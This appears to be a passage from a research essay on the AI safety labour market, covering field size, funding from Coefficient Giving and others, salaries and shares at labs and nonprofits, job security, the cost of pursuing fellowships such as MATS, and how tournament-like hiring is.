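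The table shows how much these corrections could matter. Its field sizes, growth rates and fellowship totals are within the ranges above, but the shares of people who leave and of fellows looking for work are guesses.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the field (FTEs) | 1,100 | 1,650 | 2,200 |
| New posts in a year | 330 (30%) | 578 (35%) | 880 (40%) |
| Replacements for leavers | 55 (5%) | 124 (7.5%) | 220 (10%) |
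| Total openings | 385 | 702 | 1,100 |
| Fellowships finished | 2,500 | 2,250 | 2,000 |
| Different people who want a full-time job now | 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| People per opening | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The optimistic case has more jobs than fellows, but I would not put much weight on it. It depends on every guess being favourable, and it assumes a fellow could fill any opening. Some openings are for research directors, heads of operations or people with years in government. If recent fellows can compete for only half the openings, the middle case has about four people for each of those.

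Past fellows seem to have done much better than that. Zurek notes that 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and cautiously gives a similar figure for several other programmes. If 80% of the 2026 fellows did the same, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would join the field in one year, and a field of 1,100 would more than double. So the field may be much larger than McAleese's count, or this year's fellows may have a harder time than earlier ones. Many of the 80% may also have moved on to another fellowship or a short grant rather than a lasting job.

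### Money pledged, granted and spent on staff

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supply most of its money. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone.

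Other funders are growing too. The table uses estimates from the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving money. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because it includes different grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | AI safety staff (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | 13 |
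| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 2 |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | 8 |
| Six smaller funders | about $29m | at least $50m | 8 |
| Total | about $550m | about $1.8bn | 109 |

Some money appears twice because these funders sometimes give to each other. The 2026 column also mixes firm plans with rough guesses. The bulletin's figure for Longview is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year.

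Grants often have to last for several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three. The number of jobs that a commitment can support is roughly

jobs = (M × s) / (y × c),

where M is the money committed, s is the share spent on staff, y is the number of years it has to last, and c is the yearly cost of employing one person.

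Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would support 1,000 jobs, nearly as many as McAleese found in the whole field, if it has to last two years, grantees spend 60% of it on staff, and each person costs $300,000 a year including overheads. It would support only 320 if it has to last two and a half years, 40% goes on staff, and each person costs $500,000 a year. Many of those jobs already exist, so fewer would be new. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to plan for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for top talent, which moves the total towards 320.

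Redwood shows how far a grant can outpace hiring. If it spent $35 million a year entirely on staff, at $400,000 each, it could employ 87 people. McAleese counted ten FTEs there in 2025. Even if he missed half the staff, Redwood would have to more than quadruple in size to employ that many, so much of the money will probably pay for computing.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, planned to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026 but had announced $130 million in grants by the summer, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. The $250 million for AI safety is the bulletin's estimate. The foundation lists AI resilience, which includes safety, as one of its three priority programmes. In October it gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, which will explore how AI can help with local services, the arts and journalism, according to the foundation's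 *Supporting Communities* (2026).

OpenAI itself has promised another $1 billion to help people defend essential services against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidised access to its cyber models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. The programme may create few research jobs, even if it prevents serious harm.

The largest sums are the furthest from becoming salaries. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the shares its seven co-founders had promised to give away, 80% of their holdings, were worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and that it is unclear which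 causes they will choose. Global health and animal welfare charities also hope for some of the money.

If the founders gave just 1% of their pledge to AI safety each year, it would come to $1.1 billion, slightly more than Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But the pledge is voluntary and they can revoke it, as Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out. Anthropic also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one. The cost is already in its accounts as a non-cash expense, Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Some employees have had cash to give since early 2026, when Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

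Labs and governments pay for safety jobs from their own budgets, so donations to nonprofits don't add posts there. These budgets are also harder to trace. Olson thought the labs' spending on safety roles looked negligible next to their spending on making AI more powerful. McAleese counted 135 full-time-equivalent staff across the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, about an eighth of the field.

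### Why money takes time to become jobs

Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. The bulletin's 109 staff presumably include people in other roles. If there are 60 grantmakers, each would have to award an average of about $30 million in 2026. At the OpenAI Foundation, two people would have to award $250 million.

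Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. It has tried to ease this limit by simplifying grant approval, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

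Coefficient also makes bigger grants. Its 2025 grants averaged about $1.8 million, based on the bulletin's figures, and at that size it would need about 565 grants to commit $1 billion. The four grants to Redwood, Epoch, Tsimerman and a new organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million, total more than $300 million.

As with the NIH's larger grants, this tends to favour people who already have a record. Resolution is led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. He can now hire many people, but the Institute has lost one of the few people who could direct a large research programme. The new jobs may also be slow to appear, because Resolution has to recruit supervisors from the same small pool as other employers.

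Funders are hiring more grantmakers. Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. Zurek suspects that growing any faster would lead to worse decisions. A grantmaker told her that the field usually loses too much research when a senior safety researcher moves into grantmaking, so foundations often choose an inexperienced person who cares about the problem and give them time to learn.

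Organisations also need time to plan and hire before they can use new money well, which is why Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. McAleese found that the number of technical organisations was growing by 24% a year, or about 16 new ones a year. If each started with nine people, they would create 144 jobs a year, but few organisations start that large.

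Managers may be as scarce as research supervisors. Zurek heard that advertisements for general operations and programme jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. An organisation that can't find a head of operations may have to delay hiring researchers, even if it has the money and good candidates. Founders usually need a reputation before anyone will fund them, and most people in the field build one through research, which is poor preparation for running payroll or managing 30 staff. Zurek's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and she found no solid data showing a shortage of founders.

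More grants also wouldn't help the large organisations whose managers can't get approval for more posts, since they have to win that argument internally.

One proposal would avoid much of the delay by paying established research groups to change subject. *Industrializing a small field*, an essay from August 2026, compares AI safety with American physics in the Second World War, when the science administrator Vannevar Bush recruited a handful of leading academics, who brought in others. The essay recommends that funders approach professors whose work is already useful and offer them money to do more of it. Its example is two cryptographers whose 2010 paper now influences research on checking compliance with AI agreements.

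This could add supervisors quickly, because a professor already has an office, a payroll and a research group. But most of the first jobs would go to people who already have jobs. Later hires would probably be PhD students and postdocs on temporary contracts, which would bring some of academia's surplus of job candidates into AI safety.

### People, computing power and AI agents

A safety team with money to spend may still not hire a junior researcher. In late 2025, the employers MATS Research interviewed still strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. But they expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with the judgement to choose what to study and to direct AI systems. Labs told MATS that AI would largely replace the skills they were hiring for.

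Part of the reason is that senior engineers get more from AI coding tools. The interviewees reported that senior engineers notice and fix bad program design, while junior engineers often accept whatever the AI produces and build something that others have to rewrite.

Suppose an AI safety team spends its $2 million annual budget on one senior researcher at $500,000 and five juniors at $300,000 each. If AI agents can take over the work of three juniors, the team could spend their $900,000 in pay on computing instead and get at least as much research done. Its budget would stay the same, but it would employ three people instead of six. If the agents made the team so productive that donors doubled its budget, it might employ as many people as before.

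Evidence from late 2026 suggests that safety organisations are spending more on both staff and computing. Coefficient Giving wants grantees to spend more on computing, but it also reports that they are hiring across the field and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Coefficient's announcement doesn't divide these grants between salaries and computing, so we can't tell from it whether teams now hire fewer juniors for each dollar. The hiring it reports is still evidence against the idea that automation has already made new staff unnecessary.

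Automation could cause a shortage of senior people later. In the earlier illustration, where each senior trained three juniors at a time for three years, the number of seniors grew by about 12% a year. If AI agents replaced two of the three juniors, growth would fall to under 3%. If the remaining junior could learn in one year what now takes three, growth would rise to about 16%, because each senior would again train one person a year and the new seniors would be ready sooner. Without faster training, employers might each save money by using agents but together train far fewer of the people they say they need. The shortage would matter less if AI also took over senior researchers' work, but then the field would need fewer people at every level.

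### What could end the growth

AI safety depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. By the bulletin's figures, it provided about 72% of the listed funders' money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026, if the others give as much as expected. Halving its grants would remove more than a quarter of the 2026 total. The cut would hurt groups more if other funders can't easily support them, and less if they already have a two- or three-year grant.

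Coefficient is trying to rely less on Tuna and Moskovitz. It directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That total covers all its causes, including global health.

Many of the newer sources of money depend on AI companies' share prices. A crash would shrink the Anthropic founders' pledge, the employees' gifts and the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI all at once. The labs might cut their safety teams at the same time. So having more donors may not protect the field as much as Coefficient's falling share of funding suggests. Tuna and Moskovitz could be especially important in a crash, depending on how much of their wealth is in AI.

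Employers can also change their hiring plans while money is plentiful. In the year to March 2025, 80,000 Hours saw fewer safety-related postings at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. In February 2025, the Trump administration began looking for federal jobs to cut. A researcher might be able to move from one lab to another, but a policy specialist who has spent years learning how the US government works would find it harder to replace a federal post.

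Newcomers can suffer when growth stops, even if the field doesn't shrink, as happened after the NIH's budget doubled. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 35% in a year while 5% of its staff leave has 440 openings. If its budget then levels off and 5% leave again, the field, now 1,485 people, has only 74 openings the following year, 83% fewer.

AI safety could at least cut training faster than universities can, because a fellowship can shrink its next round, while a university already has several years of PhD students enrolled. Programmes might have to make cuts, because they depend on the same donors as the employers. MATS Research acknowledges that it could not run its upcoming fellowships without Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But thousands of earlier fellows would still be looking for work, and those hoping to get in through another fellowship would find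 fewer places.

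## What do winners gain, and what do those turned away lose?

A shortage of jobs does more harm when the people who miss out are much worse off than those who get in. In Lazear and Rosen's model, this difference is W1 − W2, the winner's payment minus the loser's. In AI safety, pay varies so much between employers that some winners earn less than people who leave the field.

### Pay inside AI safety

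Frontier labs generally pay the most, and they don't always want a long record in safety research. In its job advert for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic asks for research and engineering experience but no formal credentials. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is open to people who have never worked on safety. OpenAI suggests a PhD or equivalent research experience for *Researcher, Alignment*, yet the pay starts $85,000 lower. Google's salaries are lower before bonuses and shares, judging by copies of Google DeepMind's adverts for *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training*.

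For nonprofits, Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists pay at Apollo Research, and a machine-written summary on the same site gives a pay range for FAR.AI, which does safety research in Berkeley and remotely. Jobera, another job board, lists pay at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The British government figures come from an AI Security Institute advert, *Misuse Red Team*, for researchers who attack AI models' safeguards to find weaknesses. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offers the closest equivalent to a university postdoc.

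| Employer and post | Advertised salary | Also offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, alignment | $350,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000–$500,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff scientist | $262,000–$365,000 | Shares, 25% target bonus |
| Google DeepMind, research engineer | $174,000–$253,000 | Shares, 15% target bonus |
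| Apollo Research, San Francisco | $204,000–$385,000 | |
| Center for AI Safety, senior researcher | $200,000–$250,000 | |
| FAR.AI | $120,000–$190,000 | |
| Apollo Research, London | £136,000–£258,000 | |
| AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | Employer pension |
| Alan Turing Institute, research associate | £45,505–£51,465 | Fixed-term post |

These are advertised ranges, so they don't show what a typical employee earns. But the differences are large even within London, where Apollo's lowest salary is about three times the Turing Institute's and close to the most that the AI Security Institute pays on this scale. The AI Security Institute's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary narrows the gap a little, but much of a researcher's pay is a technical allowance that doesn't count towards the pension. Someone on £145,000 has a base salary of £74,605, so the contribution is about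 £21,600, rather than the £42,000 it would be if all their pay counted.

Nonprofits don't always pay less than labs, since METR pays up to about $503,000. Labs also pay well for other kinds of safety work. InternetUA reports that an analyst at Anthropic who enforces safety rules, including those that protect children, can earn up to $285,000. That is more than the Center for AI Safety offers a senior research scientist. Pay seems to depend more on the employer than on how hard the research is.

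The typical US job posting in AI lists a salary of about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for the typical posting outside AI, according to LinkedIn data in Fox 5 NY's *AI jobs are booming and paying more*. An engineer who could get a $177,000 job but joins FAR.AI at $120,000 gives up $57,000 a year. For that engineer, W1 − W2 is negative in money alone, so they must value the work itself quite highly. For someone choosing between a $400,000 lab job and an ordinary $80,000 one, W1 − W2 is $320,000 a year.

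### Shares in the labs

Shares can be worth far more than salaries, but mostly to people who joined early. According to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), before Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the $83 offer price, these were worth roughly $235 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees.

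Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, put the average employee's holding at over $40 million. A few very large holdings pull that average up. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million, and about 600 early ones had more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee had around $10 million, a quarter of the average. These estimates are rough, since Fore puts the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more.

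A newcomer can't expect anything similar. Someone with 10,000 options at $2.91 gained about $800,000 by the time of the offering. The same number of options at $83 would have been up about $142,000 at the first day's closing price of $97.17, and would be worth nothing if the price fell below $83. New employees may get generous grants, but their gains depend on further growth from a very high starting price.

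The shares also reward people for joining the right company at the right time, whether they worked on safety or sales. A safety researcher who joined a nonprofit in 2021 may have done equally good work and gained nothing comparable. The shares therefore make a lab job a bigger prize than its salary suggests, but they don't specifically reward outstanding safety research.

### Job security

A university can't easily dismiss a tenured professor and usually can't make one change subject, but a lab can do both with its researchers. OpenAI's alignment post is "at-will", which in the United States means that either side can end the job at almost any time. OpenAI also reserves the right to change the pay.

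OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. In May 2024 it closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people, after the team's leaders left. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) cites this as a precedent for a closure in 2026. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024.

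In 2026 OpenAI closed its mission alignment team, less than a year and a half after creating it in September 2024 to promote the company's aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. The team's seven employees moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. By August, Achiam and the head of ethics were both leaving OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

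In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this in a long series of departures and closed teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this and says the team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says its research leaders in these areas all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

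Nobody appears to have lost a job in either of the 2026 reorganisations. The staff lost a team with its own purpose, and perhaps some say over what they worked on, which matters to people who took the job to do one kind of research. But they kept their salaries, and people with OpenAI on their CVs can usually find another employer. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. This evidence shows what can happen to a safety team at a lab, but it all comes from one company, so we can't infer how often it happens.

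The lack of tenure helps newcomers, because nobody can hold a post for 30 years without being useful, but the number of jobs this frees is easy to overstate. If 5% of AI safety staff leave the field each year, as the earlier illustrations assumed, the average stay is 20 years, the same as Roy and colleagues' figure for engineering professors. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic opens one post and fills another. When a lab closes a team, any staff who leave usually have much better CVs than the newcomers they compete with for jobs elsewhere.

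The bigger advantage is that employers can create posts more readily. Giving someone tenure can commit a university to millions of dollars in salary. A nonprofit with a two-year grant can hire someone at $200,000 a year for a total of $400,000, and let them go if the grant ends or the work is poor. So job insecurity for people in the field probably helps people outside it get a first chance.

### The cost of trying

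Suppose a graduate could take an ordinary job at $80,000 a year but wants to become a professor. They spend six years on a PhD at $40,000 a year and three years as a postdoc at $65,000. These are round assumptions, in the range that US science departments commonly pay. Over nine years they earn $435,000 instead of $720,000, so they give up $285,000. I'll assume their chance of becoming a professor is 20%, the lower end of Freeman and Van Reenen's estimate for life-science postdocs.

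Suppose the same graduate tries AI safety. They study for six months without pay while applying to fellowships. MATS currently advertises a $19,200 stipend for its 12-week summer programme, plus free housing, food and travel. If they get in, they spend three months there and another three looking for a job, and give up $60,800 over the year. If no fellowship accepts them, they return to ordinary work after nine months, having given up $60,000. A fairly strong applicant who tries several fellowships might have a one-in-five chance of getting one, though that figure is a guess. With a 75% chance of a job afterwards, their overall chance of getting a job this way is 15%.

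| | Professor | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 9 years | 9 to 12 months |
| Income given up, if they could earn $80,000 | $285,000 | about $60,000 |
| Income given up, if they could earn $177,000 | $1,158,000 | $133,000–$158,000 |
| Chance of the intended job | 20% | 15% |
| Income given up for each person who succeeds, at $80,000 | $1.4 million | $400,000 |

The odds are about equally bad, but the academic gives up nearly five times as much income and learns the result eight years later. The example leaves out tax and pay rises and assumes everyone stays for the postdoc. It also treats a PhD only as a cost, though many people enjoy doing one. Free housing and food make the fellowship cheaper than the example suggests.

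People can risk much less by keeping their jobs until a fellowship accepts them. They would then give up only six months' pay minus the stipend, or $20,800, with a 75% chance of success. This works best for people who can study in the evenings and whose employers would take them back.

People who did a PhD in order to enter AI safety risk much more. Six years at $40,000 instead of $80,000 costs them $240,000 before they apply for anything. Most of them probably also wanted a PhD for other reasons, so not all of that is a cost of trying AI safety. But as long as some employers prefer doctoral-level experience, the three-month fellowship can be the last step of a path nearly as long as the academic one.

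OpenAI's (2026) pilot Safety Fellowship is something between a short fellowship and a job. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and pays a monthly stipend. Fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, so they may get less practice at a lab employee's work.

### What the unsuccessful keep

Advisers at 80,000 Hours concede that some people who try technical AI safety won't get a job in it. They feel comfortable recommending it anyway, because the skills are useful in other work. Someone who has learned machine learning could advise policymakers, move into information security, or earn a high salary and donate part of it. The advisers also suggest working as a software or machine-learning engineer first, which improves a person's chances in AI safety and gives them a good job to return to.

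For engineers, this is largely right. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. That is more than 450 times McAleese's count of everyone working on AI safety worldwide. Employers posted 331,445 such jobs in 2025. Young people are getting some of them. "AI engineer" was the fastest-growing job title among young workers for the second year running, according to CBS News' *This is the fastest-growing job for young workers, LinkedIn says*. An engineer who takes such a job can still apply to work in AI safety later, since OpenAI will consider people for agent safety without previous work in the field.

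But much of this security comes from being an engineer, not from having tried AI safety. A strong programmer who spends three months studying how a model represents facts will still be one afterwards, but someone who could not have got an engineering job before the fellowship may not be able to get one after it. We also can't tell much from the number of postings about how many a beginner could fill, particularly now that AI agents do a lot of junior coding.

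Employers in almost any industry know roughly what a doctorate in chemistry is, while few outside AI safety will have heard of MATS. A fellow's most valuable asset may be a mentor's recommendation, which counts for most with employers who know the mentor. Academics who fail to get a faculty job have a more widely recognised credential, but they have usually given up years of income to earn it.

People who do operations or fieldbuilding, such as running training programmes or advising donors, have a harder time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* divides operations into specialist work, such as finance and law, and work that requires knowing the field, such as programme management. An accountant can join an AI safety nonprofit and later take an accounting job elsewhere. A fieldbuilder needs contacts and a sense of the field's priorities, which Zurek thinks nobody can bring in from another field.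 That knowledge would presumably be of little use to an employer outside AI safety. Zurek also found few programmes for generalists, so their most promising way in is through personal connections, and applicants without those may learn very little from a rejection.

People who change careers late give up more because they earn more. A manager on $177,000 who spends six months on a fellowship and a job search loses $69,300 after the stipend, over three times as much as the graduate on $80,000. Zurek describes the move from business into senior AI safety operations as extremely hard even for experienced people, though employers say they are short of them. A manager who doesn't find a job in AI safety can probably return to business, but may have to explain the gap and accept a less senior post.

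Policy specialists often need to live in a particular capital and hold the right citizenship, and some jobs also require a security clearance. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but staff in its other posts must meet civil service nationality rules. Some clearances require two years of recent residence in Britain, and the most demanding requires ten or more. So an engineer and a policy researcher who both come from abroad could finish the same fellowship with very different job prospects.

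Someone who is offered a job can still lose it if they can't get a visa. MATS will cover a J-1, a temporary exchange visa, but a fellow who wants to stay in the United States permanently will need a different one. Anthropic promises to make every reasonable effort to get visas for the people it hires, but says it can't do so for every role and candidate. Someone who moves to another country for a fellowship and then can't stay loses more than the income in the table, because they have to start again somewhere with fewer AI safety employers.

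Finally, some people neither get a lasting job nor leave. Someone who did two 12-week fellowships a year on MATS's terms would earn $38,400 and have free housing for 24 weeks, with no stipend for the other 28. That is about what the imaginary PhD student earned, but without a degree. Extensions of 6 to 12 months make this less precarious, and one more fellowship can make sense for someone who is still learning quickly. But someone on a fourth or fifth fellowship is more like a long-term postdoc than the newcomers fellowships are meant for.

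Employers could take on some of the cost. According to its *Careers* page, METR pays applicants for work tests and for in-person trials, which typically last about two days, and reimburses their travel. People who come close to getting a job there are therefore paid for their work even if they are turned down, though this doesn't help anyone rejected based on their CV.

### What placement rates measure

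MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". It previously reported 80% for alumni from before 2025. The drop might mean that recent fellows are having more trouble finding work in the field. If the older group's rate is still 80%, the rate for the newer fellows is only 60% if they make up a quarter of the new total, or 70% if they make up half.

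The difference may have more innocent explanations. Recent fellows have had less time to find work, and some of the older group may have left the field. The two figures may also count different things. The 75% covers only those who work in the field now, while Zurek describes the 80% as people who "went on to work on AI safety", which could include someone who did so for a year and then quit.

The 75% is five times the roughly 15% of PhDs who become professors, but the two figures measure different outcomes, so AI safety doesn't necessarily offer five times better odds. MATS counts a junior engineer at a nonprofit, a civil servant and possibly someone on a second fellowship as successes, while the academic figure covers only one kind of job, which in most fields takes years to reach. A fairer comparison would be with the share of PhDs who do research of any kind, in a university, a company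 or a government laboratory.

NCSES's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of new PhDs who go into research. Of those who had a firm job or postdoc in the United States in 2024, 39% were going to a postdoc, so at least that many would be doing research. The share would be 55% if a quarter of the others had research jobs, and 85% if three-quarters did. MATS's 75% falls within that range, so most or all of the apparent gap between the two fields could come from different definitions of success.

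Even this comparison is too favourable to PhDs, because it leaves out everyone who had no firm plans when they graduated. Placement rates for fellowships can also be too high if unsuccessful alumni are less likely to answer a survey or keep an online profile up to date. A programme might trace 80% of its alumni and find that 75% of those work in the field. The true rate could be anywhere from 60%, if none of the untraced alumni work in the field, to 80%, if all of them do. Programmes also report these rates themselves and use them to attract donors and applicants.

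MATS is probably not typical either. Zurek points to its prestige and thinks short or remote programmes may place fewer people. She also thinks a programme that admits people with little commitment to AI safety will keep fewer of them in the field, though it might change more careers by persuading a few to stay.

Above all, a placement rate doesn't show how much difference the fellowship made. MATS is so selective that many of its fellows would presumably have found work in AI safety without it. Fellows are best compared with the 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist. Suppose 75% of the fellows were working in the field two years later. If 60% of the waitlisted applicants were too, being turned away would have lowered their chances of working in the field by about 15 percentage points, and perhaps delayed some of them. If only 20% were, rejection would have kept many promising people out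 of the field. Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to rejected applicants, although MATS has their names and email addresses.

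## Which AI safety jobs are most and least like a tournament?

MATS and a nonprofit that can't find a head of operations both reject almost everyone who applies, but only MATS's selection resembles a tournament. The 63 people on the MATS waitlist for summer 2026 missed out because others ranked higher for a fixed number of places. The nonprofit's job is still open because it didn't want to hire any of the applicants.

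The table applies four of the five tests for a tournament to eight kinds of work. It leaves out the fifth, whether incumbents gain from more entrants, because the answer is nearly the same for all eight. A professor's lab depends on the work of people who hope to become professors, but most AI safety employers get little from applicants except a wider choice of whom to hire. Fellowship mentors are a partial exception, since they get free help for a few months.

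| Kind of work | Fixed number of places? | Does rank decide? | Large gap between winning and losing? | Are the costs wasted elsewhere? | How like a tournament? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Yes, in each round | Usually | Moderate, mostly from better odds later | Few, for people who keep their jobs | Most |
| Research at frontier labs | Partly, since managers must approve posts | Probably, among people above a high bar | Very large for some | Few, for engineers | Fairly |
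| Policy | Often in government, less so in nonprofits | Yes, but only among eligible people | Varies | Many, if the knowledge concerns one government | Somewhat |
| Nonprofit research | Only until the next grant or supervisor arrives | Sometimes, though some posts stay open | Often small | Few, for engineers | Slightly |
| Safety engineering on products | Partly | Labs mostly move their own staff | Small for people already at the lab | Few | Slightly |
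| Operations | No, since many posts stay open | No, employers apply a standard | Small for specialists | Many, for knowledge of the field | Hardly |
| Security | No, demand is wide | Probably not | Small, because other jobs pay well | Very few | Hardly |
| Founding an organisation | No, founders create posts | Only for grants and incubator places | Varies | Many, if the organisation fails | Least |

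The evidence is much better for some rows than others. MATS has published a lot about its fellowship, but the evidence on policy and security is little more than a few people's impressions.

### Fellowship places

A fellowship round is a tournament because the number of offers depends little on how many strong people apply. MATS planned to take about 120 fellows in summer 2026 and made 126 offers. If another 200 excellent people had applied, it would probably have made about the same number of offers to a stronger group.

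Admission to MATS is dozens of small contests, because each mentor group ranks its own applicants. A popular group's tenth choice may be a better researcher than an obscure group's first choice and still not get in. An applicant's chances therefore depend partly on guessing which mentors others will apply to.

Some programmes decide how many people to admit after assessing the applicants. According to someone who rates applicants for ML4Good, which runs week-long bootcamps, the programme takes 15 people if 15 out of 100 applicants pass the bar, and can take 25 if 25 pass. As long as there are enough beds, those applicants compete against a standard more than against each other.

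### From one programme to the next

A fellowship place is worth more if it also improves a person's next application. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* groups programmes into four levels, from introductory courses of five or six days to paid, full-time fellowships such as MATS. People need "career capital" both to move up a level and to get a job. This is mostly published work, though a line on a CV also helps. According to the guide, many people will probably do several part-time fellowships in a row. Its guess, based on anecdotes, is that the typical person accepted at the top level has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine-learning conference.

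Suppose a part-time programme raises someone's chance of getting into MATS from 5% to 10%, and they value a MATS place at $50,000. The programme is then worth $2,500 to them, apart from anything they learn. In Lazear and Rosen's terms, each later prize increases W1 − W2, the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, in the earlier contest. Early luck also affects later contests. If one noisy CV screen separates two equally good applicants, the one who gets in will look stronger the next time they both apply.

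An earlier programme appears to help but is far from compulsory. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine selective programmes. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did one afterwards. MATS tends to come later in people's careers, as 15.1% of its fellows had done another fellowship first and 6.9% did one afterwards. For the ERA fellowship, the figures were 9.5% before and 20.2% after, so it may feed people into other programmes.

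These figures are probably too low, because people often leave less selective programmes off LinkedIn. But even if the true share of fellows who had done an earlier fellowship were three times as high, most would still have entered without one.

MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* also found that collecting programmes doesn't help much. It counted how many kinds of AI safety involvement each applicant reported. When used to pick which of two applicants a mentor had ranked, the count was right about 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. One serious research project may be worth more than three short courses, but the count doesn't reflect that difference.

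Agreeing with the field about the risks mattered more. MATS asked applicants to put risks from AI in order and compared their answers with a reference list. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth that matched the list most closely, and 3.8% in the fifth that matched it least. Courses may still help indirectly by teaching people what the field worries about.

Training with a particular mentor may help a great deal. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* followed 23 of Neel Nanda's trainees who applied for summer 2026. Thirteen of them, or 57%, made a ranked list, compared with 19% of all empirical-track applicants who reached mentor review. But Nanda had presumably picked promising people to train, and he may have ranked some of them himself.

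### Research and engineering posts

Research posts at frontier labs pay the most in the field, with advertised salaries of up to $500,000 plus shares. They probably also attract many capable applicants. But no lab seems to publish how many qualified people it turns away, so it is hard to tell whether labs choose the best of many good candidates or hire everyone who clears a very high bar. Where managers can't get approval for another post, they must choose by ranking candidates against each other.

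Engineering jobs that involve putting safety methods into products are different, because labs mostly fill them with their own engineers and outsiders often don't compete for them. Someone in such a job might have to make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS's interviews with employers, this work takes senior engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry.

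Lazear and Rosen designed their model for promotions inside a firm, so a contest among a lab's own engineers could be a tournament too. But a sideways move to a safety team need not bring a large pay rise, and an engineer who isn't chosen still has a job at the lab. Getting an engineering job there is the harder step for an outsider. Fellows with special expertise, such as in testing language models, have a better chance of a research post. Employers suggested giving fellows access to a large shared codebase so they could practise working on other people's code.

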